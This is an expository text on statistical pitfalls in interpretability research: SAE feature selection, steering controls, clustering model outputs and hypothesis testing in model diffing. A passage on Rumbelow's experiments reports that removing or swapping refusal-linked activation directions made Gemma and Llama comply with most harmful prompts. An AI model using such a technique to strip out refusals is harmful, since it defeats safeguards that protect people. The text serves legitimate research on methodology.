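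2. Make a decoy for each feature. The decoys have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals have, but the calculation never uses the labels.
3. Fit one classifier to all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.
4. For each feature, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which

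(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and select the features with W ≥ t.

If the features are uncorrelated, a decoy can be fresh random numbers with the right variance. Otherwise, it is a weighted combination of the real features plus noise. A feature that adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label is equally likely to score above or below its decoy. The number of features that score at least t below their decoys therefore estimates how many useless features score at least t above theirs.

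With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 features. The formula then allows at most 11 features to have lost to their decoys by the margin required for selection. The method suits SAEs because it handles correlated features well. A feature doesn't count as a discovery if it follows sentiment only because it tends to be active alongside another feature on the list.

The guarantee requires that swapping a feature with its decoy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a Gaussian distribution, so they are almost never exactly zero, but SAE features often are. One of the highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of sentences. If the classifier treats the two kinds of column differently, useless features no longer outscore their decoys half the time, and the false discovery rate could exceed 10%.

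Selection bias also affects the paper's measures of success. The selected features had an average W 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and Cohen's d between the two groups was 1.79. But Enkhbayar used W to form the groups. If W were normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2 and a d above 2.5, so only the ratio is higher than this noise would produce. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to fit it. Without the penalty, a classifier fitted to 1,024 columns of noise would match about 72% of random labels.

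Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it does not show that the rejected 75% carry no such information.

Even a perfect set of decoys would fail to screen out a feature that is active on the word "wonderful", because that word does predict a positive review. Unlike a chance finding, a confounded finding reappears in new data from the same source, because the association is real and only its interpretation is wrong, as with the reasoning features that respond to "wait". To detect the confounding, the analyst has to break the association by changing either the text or the activations.

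### Features that predict the output without affecting it

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of a confounded feature. Two numbers inside a network are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output.

To find out how often SAE features are like this, they used four language models and 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or completing a subtraction. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755, so luck in the selection couldn't carry over to the measurements. Their main selection method was FDFI, an importance score that allows for dependence between features, followed by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

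For each feature, they compared two predictions of how an intervention changes the log-probability of the correct answer. The first comes from a linear probe, which regresses the output on the feature's activation across prompts. The other, called the attribution, uses the network's gradient, which gives the change in output for a tiny change in each activation:

attribution = average over prompts of (change to the activations) · (gradient of the output).

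Calculating it takes one backward pass per prompt. In the table of results, the sign columns cover ablations, which remove a feature's contribution from the activations. The last three columns show how often the feature with the strongest steering effect ranked first under each score, when the steering step equaled the feature's maximum activation.

| Model | Median size of attribution relative to probe coefficient | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, probe | Strongest feature ranked first by attribution | By FDFI | By probe coefficient |
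|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The probe often did worse than a coin toss, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token of a prompt, so it predicted no effect for the many selected features that were active only at earlier tokens.

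Guo and colleagues also compared feature selection methods on held-out prompts. They chose up to ten features per task with each method and ablated them together. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every model and task. They also had larger effects on average than the FDFI sets in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-2B.

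Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked of the 39 features that FDFI selected barely changed that probability, whereas ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required such a contrast, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

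They also proved that more sophisticated scores can't solve the problem if they use only recorded activations and outputs. Their evaluation prompts came in groups of at most 11, so the differences between the activations in a group span at most ten dimensions. A steering direction lies almost entirely outside that span. A term that is zero at every recorded activation can therefore be added to the network's output to give it any slope along the steering direction. So two networks could match on all the recorded data and respond to steering in opposite ways. This is possible because there are far fewer points than dimensions, which is also why projections of noise can show almost any pattern.

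The attribution is by definition the effect of a tiny change, so it is unsurprising that it was accurate for small steering steps. At five times the maximum activation, it was wrong by more than half its own size for most features. The ablations on held-out prompts are a more demanding test, but a feature whose removal disrupts the model's answers in general would rank highly even if it had nothing to do with capitals or subtraction.

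### The best of many interventions

Ma and colleagues took the three features with the largest d in one layer of Gemma-3-12B and steered the model by separately adding each to the activations at twice its maximum strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The lowest figure is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. However large the drop, we can't tell whether the features had anything to do with reasoning without knowing what an equally large push in a random direction would do.

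Testing a selected intervention on fresh prompts removes the ordinary selection bias, as it does in a sweep over layers and steering strengths. But the chosen direction may also have a real effect that many other directions share. That effect will reappear on fresh prompts, so detecting the problem requires comparing the chosen direction with others.

A single random direction is too weak a comparison for a selected one. If the analyst's 100 candidates are no better than random, the best of them will still beat one random direction 100 times out of 101. The analyst should draw 100 random directions, choose the best by the same rule, and compare the two on fresh prompts.

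Exemplar partitioning, a method for clustering activations, illustrates both the search and these controls. It processes activations in sequence and starts a new region whenever one lies too far from the first member of every existing region. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts. For each concept, she picked the region that best distinguished passages containing the concept from contrasting ones, then scored it on held-out passages. With 5,796 regions in Gemma-2-2B-it, the average AUC was 0.881, the highest of eight configurations that ranged from 0.755 to 0.881. Choosing the best of the eight probably inflates this figure only slightly, because each score is an average over 500 concepts.

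Scoring on held-out passages doesn't correct for the number of regions, just as it didn't for the random features in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder SAEs. In round data with concepts 9 standard deviations apart, the best of 5,796 random directions would have an AUC of about 0.69, and the best of 226 about 0.64. So a finer partition would score somewhat higher even if its regions meant nothing. Rumbelow's scores rose from 0.810 with 226 regions to 0.864 with 5,796 when she used the average direction of each region. Much of that rise could come from having more regions to choose from, though she takes it as a sign that finer regions match the concepts better.

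On the same benchmark, an SAE's score rises from 0.755 when each concept has one feature assigned in advance to 0.911 when the analyst picks the best of 16,384 features for each concept. Some of the improvement may come from replacing badly assigned features. A classifier that only counts words scores 0.931, so detecting words is enough to score high on this benchmark.

Rumbelow's experiments on refusal include the controls that Ma and colleagues' steering experiment lacked. In one experiment, she found a region that contained most of the refusals and removed the direction of its first member from the activations. Refusal on held-out prompts fell by up to 96 percentage points. Removing the directions of other regions with similar size and spread had no effect. These are better controls than random directions because they come from the model's own activations, so they are the same kind of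 result that the search produces.

In another experiment, she replaced each activation's component along the harmful regions with the corresponding component of the average benign region. She tried this at four layers in each of two models and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the replies to 32 harmful prompts. At layer 14, compliance rose from zero to 88% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B-it and 91% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At most of the other layers, it reached 12% to 22%. Picking the best of four layers can't account for this difference. If the true rate at layer 14 were 20%, the chance of 28 or more of the 32 prompts succeeding would be less than one in a trillion.

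In both models, the swap had much less effect at the layer that best separated harmful from benign prompts than at the most effective layer. Compliance at the best-separated layer reached only 22% in Gemma and 16% in Llama. An analyst who chose that layer would have concluded that the regions had only a weak effect on refusal.

Removing an equal number of random directions at layer 14 left compliance at zero in both models. In Llama, removing the harmful component without replacing it raised compliance to 34%, so those directions matter. In Gemma, the same removal left compliance at zero, so this control doesn't distinguish the harmful directions from random ones. Swapping the component along random directions would be a closer control.

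### What counts as equal strength

Random directions are also a weak control because removing them changes an activation much less than removing the harmful component does. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 30 random directions account for about 1.3% of an activation's squared length if activations are spread evenly in all directions. A fair comparison requires changes of equal strength, but strength can be defined in several ways.

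In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences in which the correct next word was "is" for one and "are" for the other. They copied the values of a small group of SAE features from one sentence to the other and checked whether the model's preferred answer changed. They then repeated the intervention with a different way of calculating the same features' values. On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the original intervention switched the answer 175 times. When they scaled the alternative to the same total length, it failed to produce 11 of these switches and produced one that the original had not. When they scaled it to produce the same overall change in the model's next-word probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the results matched on every input.

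The ranking differed on 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself". Matching the length separately at each token came closest to the original effect, with an average gap of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching the change in probabilities. So neither method is best in general, although 24 inputs are too few to say much about why.

Zhang and colleagues' distinction also applies to comparisons between selected and random directions, though they didn't make such comparisons. If the random direction has the same length as the selected one, the comparison shows whether the selected direction affects the output more. If the analyst instead scales the random direction until it changes the next-word probabilities as much as the selected direction does, the comparison shows whether the selected direction's effect is more specific to the behaviour. A direction that damages every answer could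 pass the first comparison but would probably fail the second.

Their study also handles selection among interventions well. They chose the feature groups by intervening on development sentences, then kept those groups fixed. For one already selected configuration, they fixed the new sentences and the analysis before taking any measurements. The scaling is still a diagnostic because it uses the model's output on the sentence being evaluated.

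### Interventions on untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Interventions don't prevent this, because changing an untrained network's activations still changes its output.

For example, suppose an analyst searches for a direction that makes a language model say "good" rather than "bad". Apart from a normalisation step, the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation by a vector of weights for that token. The most effective direction at the last layer is therefore the difference between the vectors for "good" and "bad". In 4,096 dimensions, a step along it changes the difference between the two scores about 64 times as much as a typical random step of the same length, on every prompt. This holds even if all the weights are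 random, so the direction would pass the test on fresh prompts and easily beat the random directions even in an untrained model.

Only repeating the search on randomised copies of the network, as for probes, would show this.

Directions in a trained network can mislead in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues that changing activations along a chosen set of directions can alter a model's answer through dormant pathways, which play no part in its ordinary behaviour. An analyst can check for this by removing those directions on ordinary prompts, which should have little effect if the pathway is dormant. That test isn't conclusive, because removing directions the model does use can also have little effect if other parts of the network compensate (the hydra effect).

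## Searching for groups in model behaviour

Many researchers look for groups in what a model writes instead of in its activations. They collect the model's answers and turn each one into a vector with an embedding model, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They then project and cluster the vectors, ask a language model to name the clearest clusters, and treat each named cluster as a behaviour, a type of conversation or a persona.

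The geometry is the same as for activations. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses 1,536-dimensional vectors to sort conversations between people and language models. A set of 200 conversations would give about 0.13 points per dimension, so few that a search over every direction could show any grouping of them.

### Choices that multiply the search

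The choice of prompts can determine the clusters, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If an analyst collects 50 answers to each of 20 prompts and asks for 20 clusters, each cluster will probably contain the answers to one prompt.

The analyst must also choose the number of clusters in advance, because the pipeline above starts with k-means. The pipeline then uses a language model to decide which clusters to merge. Having a language model invent the labels directly is less stable, since the paper reports that the results change when the data set is shuffled. Many analysts also plot the vectors with t-SNE or UMAP, nonlinear projections that keep neighbours together and can split a continuous cloud into separate groups. Three embedding models, three sets of prompts, nine numbers of clusters, three projection methods and three labelling models make 729 combinations.

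The choice of labelling model and prompt can by itself produce a false result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studied research in which a language model labels texts and the researcher tests hypotheses on the labels. Where no true difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Reaching that rate would take about 56 independent tests at the 5% level. Fewer may be enough here, because a labelling model that makes more mistakes on one group of texts than on another creates a difference that more data won't remove. The paper suggests fixing the combinations in advance and reporting all of them.

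### Testing hypotheses about two models

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that compares a model before and after a change.

1. Sort the prompts into contexts, each covering one topic or trait, and collect answers from both models.
2. For each context, show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model and ask for one hypothesis about how the models differ.
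3. Give another language model the hypothesis and a single answer to a prompt that played no part in step 2. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores how well the answer fits the original model's description.
4. Test whether the original model's answers score higher, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to all the hypotheses from one set of prompts.

The pipeline therefore tests hypotheses on fresh outputs and corrects for the number tested. Pope and colleagues ran it on three changes: training a Llama model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts in another, and training a third to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

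| Change to the model | Persona statements (135 hypotheses) | Wikipedia sentence openings (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 73% |
| Editing facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 46% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 5% |

If two models were identical, testing 135 hypotheses at an uncorrected 5% threshold would still leave about 7 that passed by chance. No hypothesis about the Harry Potter model survived on the persona statements. A lack of data doesn't explain this, because each hypothesis had 400 judgments, compared with 120 and 200 for the other two changes. The same model showed differences on the sentence openings, where it often left answers incomplete or got facts wrong. An analyst who tried only one set of prompts would have called the model either unchanged or impaired, depending on the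 set.

The number of surviving hypotheses also depends on which model scores the answers. For the edited model, an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts survived with one scoring model, compared with 14 and 17 with two others. All three ranked the changes in the same order.

A hypothesis that passes the test helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be false. According to one hypothesis, the original model tends to make narrative asides and contradictory claims, and occasionally approves of problematic statements. This hypothesis could pass even if only the asides were real. The analyst could test each part separately, but would then have to correct for more hypotheses.

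Pope and colleagues also checked whether the pipeline could recover a known difference, by instructing one copy of a model to adopt each of 36 personas. They counted a run as successful if a hypothesis from any of 35 other contexts matched the persona, and every run succeeded. That criterion is lenient, because if the language model judging the matches had a 5% false-positive rate, 83% of runs would succeed by chance. The stronger evidence is that, on average, 65% of the contexts recovered the persona, although only 10% did for one persona.

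*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering more directly. A language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. The pipeline embeds and clusters these differences, and a language model turns each cluster into a hypothesis that attributes the behaviour to whichever model most of the cluster's differences point to. If a coin toss decided which model each of 20 differences pointed to, the majority would still contain 59% of them on average.

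Kempf and colleagues test each hypothesis on 500 other prompts, but their main evaluation doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses. Some of their findings would survive any reasonable correction. One hypothesis was that a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice more often than the original. It applied to 17 of the new prompts (3.4%) and identified the right model every time. Random guessing would do that about once in 130,000 tries. Other findings can be confirmed without a language model. For example, the same model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

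The prompts also limit what the search can find. Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither their pipeline nor one based on a sparse autoencoder detected the assumption, because it never appeared in the answers to these prompts.

### How many untested hypotheses fail

Few pipelines both use fresh outputs and correct for the number of hypotheses. Pope and colleagues note that two earlier tools for describing model behaviour, Report Cards and VibeCheck, lack rigorous statistical validation. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five methods that use no statistical test. In each method, a language model looks for patterns in a target model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. Madras and colleagues then retried every reported pattern on 100 fresh queries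 and called it verified if the p-value was at most 0.05.

On the text tasks, the methods reported an average of 6.0 to 7.5 patterns per run, of which 1.0 to 4.0 passed verification. Overall, about a third of these patterns passed, compared with about 40% on the image tasks. These shares slightly overstate the proportion of real patterns, since a false pattern passes about 5% of the time. In one setting, the method asked the target about its own behaviour, and only 0.28 of 7.5 patterns passed, which is no better than chance.

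Madras and colleagues then reserved half of the queries for testing and corrected for the number of hypotheses. 92% of the remaining patterns were verified on the text tasks and 84% on the image tasks. This procedure yielded 36% fewer verified patterns for the same number of queries.

Their correction uses e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 when the hypothesis is false. One way to convert a p-value to an e-value is to calculate 0.5/√p, so p = 0.01 gives 5. The analyst can multiply the e-values from successive fresh batches, and the product stays valid even if the analyst decides after each batch whether to continue, which ordinary p-values don't allow. With K hypotheses and a 10% limit on false discoveries, the procedure accepts the k highest-scoring hypotheses if the lowest of them scores at least 10K/k. K has to include every hypothesis tested because, as Madras and colleagues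 point out, keeping only the highest scores and correcting for that smaller number brings the selection bias back.

The paper's own method, DISCO, uses e-values to direct more queries to promising hypotheses. On the text tasks, it reported 7.4 patterns per run, of which 7.1 were verified. A simpler version, which tested hypotheses on fresh queries but did not correct for the number of hypotheses, did about as well, with 7.9 of 8.4 verified. The fresh queries therefore probably explain most of the high verification rate in these experiments. In simulations where real behaviours were rare, however, the simpler version exceeded its limit on false discoveries.

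### Repeating the whole study

Because new answers are usually easy to generate, an analyst can often repeat the entire study with new prompts, answers and clusters. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) repeated its search for behaviour clusters on eight random samples of prompts and training examples, and reported that the same clusters kept appearing in manual review. Reviewers who already know the clusters may recognise them too easily, so the result would be more convincing if they matched clusters across samples without knowing the original ones.

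Repeating a test on fresh answers works well for differences between models, because which model wrote each answer doesn't depend on the search. It works less well for showing that one model's answers fall into separate types. Suppose the answers vary smoothly from cautious to bold, and the analyst reports a cautious persona and a bold one. Fresh answers sorted into these personas by a language model will again differ in caution, just as the two halves of a bell curve differ when it is cut in the middle. To support a claim of separate types, the analyst could score fresh answers for caution and check whether the distribution of scores has two peaks.

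### Names for meaningless clusters

A language model asked to name a cluster may find a theme even in unrelated texts, so a fluent name is weak evidence. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) measure such evidence by dividing the chance that a real result looks convincing by the chance that a false one does. With their illustrative figures, a real cluster gets a convincing name 90% of the time and a meaningless one 2% of the time, a ratio of 45. If the analyst tries 20 independent settings and keeps the most convincing name, a meaningless cluster gets a convincing name 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 3.

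The analyst can estimate how often the labelling model names meaningless clusters by shuffling the texts among clusters and running the model on the result. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, sorted 38,639 Twitter biographies into ten clusters with each of three methods, and into ten more at random. They asked 39 people and ChatGPT to name all 40 clusters from their top words and 20 sample biographies, or to write "None" if no name fitted. They warn that a few texts from a random cluster can look coherent to a person, because people tend to see patterns in noise. If a labelling model names every random cluster, real clusters can't be named more often, so a name is no evidence that a cluster is real. Labelling models may differ in how readily they answer "None", so the analyst should run the check with the model and prompt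 used in the study.

The analyst can also test whether the names are useful. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) gave a language model the names and descriptions of 64 clusters and asked it to assign each held-out text to one. It was right 56% of the time, against 1.6% for guessing. With names of shuffled clusters, accuracy should be close to guessing. But accuracy would also be high for names of pieces of a continuous cloud, so the analyst still needs to compare the clusters with Gaussian data with the same covariance.

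For a comparison of two models, the equivalent check is to swap the models' answers on a random half of the prompts and rerun the pipeline, including the step that proposes hypotheses. Any hypothesis that still passes is false. The reruns need no new answers from the models. Pope and colleagues report a cost of roughly $0.09 per hypothesis, so a run with 135 hypotheses costs about $12, and 19 such runs cost about $230.

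### A corrected search with numbers

Suppose an analyst compares versions A and B of a model on 100 prompts. A pipeline tests 1,000 hypotheses of the form "B does this more than A" and reports the 40 with the most support. Even if the versions don't differ, B would typically win at least 59 of the 100 comparisons for each of the 40, with an average of about 61. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59 wins, so all 40 hypotheses would look significant.

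The analyst then writes 100 fresh prompts and collects one answer to each from both versions. For each hypothesis, a language model that isn't told which version wrote which answer picks the answer that shows the behaviour more. If the hypothesis is false, B wins half of the comparisons on average and wins at least 59 of them 4.4% of the time. With a threshold of 59 wins, about 1.8 of 40 false hypotheses would pass on average. The Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/40 = 0.00125 requires 66 wins, and about 0.04 would pass.

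The next table assumes that 10 of the 40 hypotheses are real and that B wins 70% of the comparisons for each of those.

| Rule | Wins needed out of 100 | Real hypotheses found, out of 10 | False hypotheses accepted, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each hypothesis | 59 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | about 62 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 66 | 8.4 | 0.03 |

If B won only 60% of the comparisons for the ten real hypotheses, tests with a Bonferroni correction would detect about one of them. With 400 fresh prompts, they would detect about eight.

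These figures assume that every comparison uses a different prompt. Suppose the analyst collects five pairs of answers to each of 20 prompts. If the versions were identical, this would make no difference, because every comparison would still be an independent coin toss. But two versions often differ on individual prompts in ways that don't generalise. If the results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 comparisons give only as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33 independent ones. A false hypothesis then reaches 66 wins about 4% of the time, and about 1.5 of 40 pass the Bonferroni correction. The analyst can avoid this by averaging the results for each prompt and treating the 20 averages as the data.

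For the same reason, the analyst should hold out whole prompts rather than individual answers, just as they would hold out whole documents when the data are tokens. Pope and colleagues keep all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split. They also test hypotheses on other contexts, where the average AUC for the surviving persona hypotheses falls from 0.74 to 0.69 for the model trained on reasoning and from 0.63 to 0.57 for the edited model.

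Their test still treats each judgment as independent, which matters for the questions about misconceptions. There are only 817 of these, or about 54 per context, so Pope and colleagues collected 20 to 100 answers to each. Up to 400 judgments per hypothesis therefore come from at most a few dozen questions, and the p-values for the surviving hypotheses in that column may be too small.
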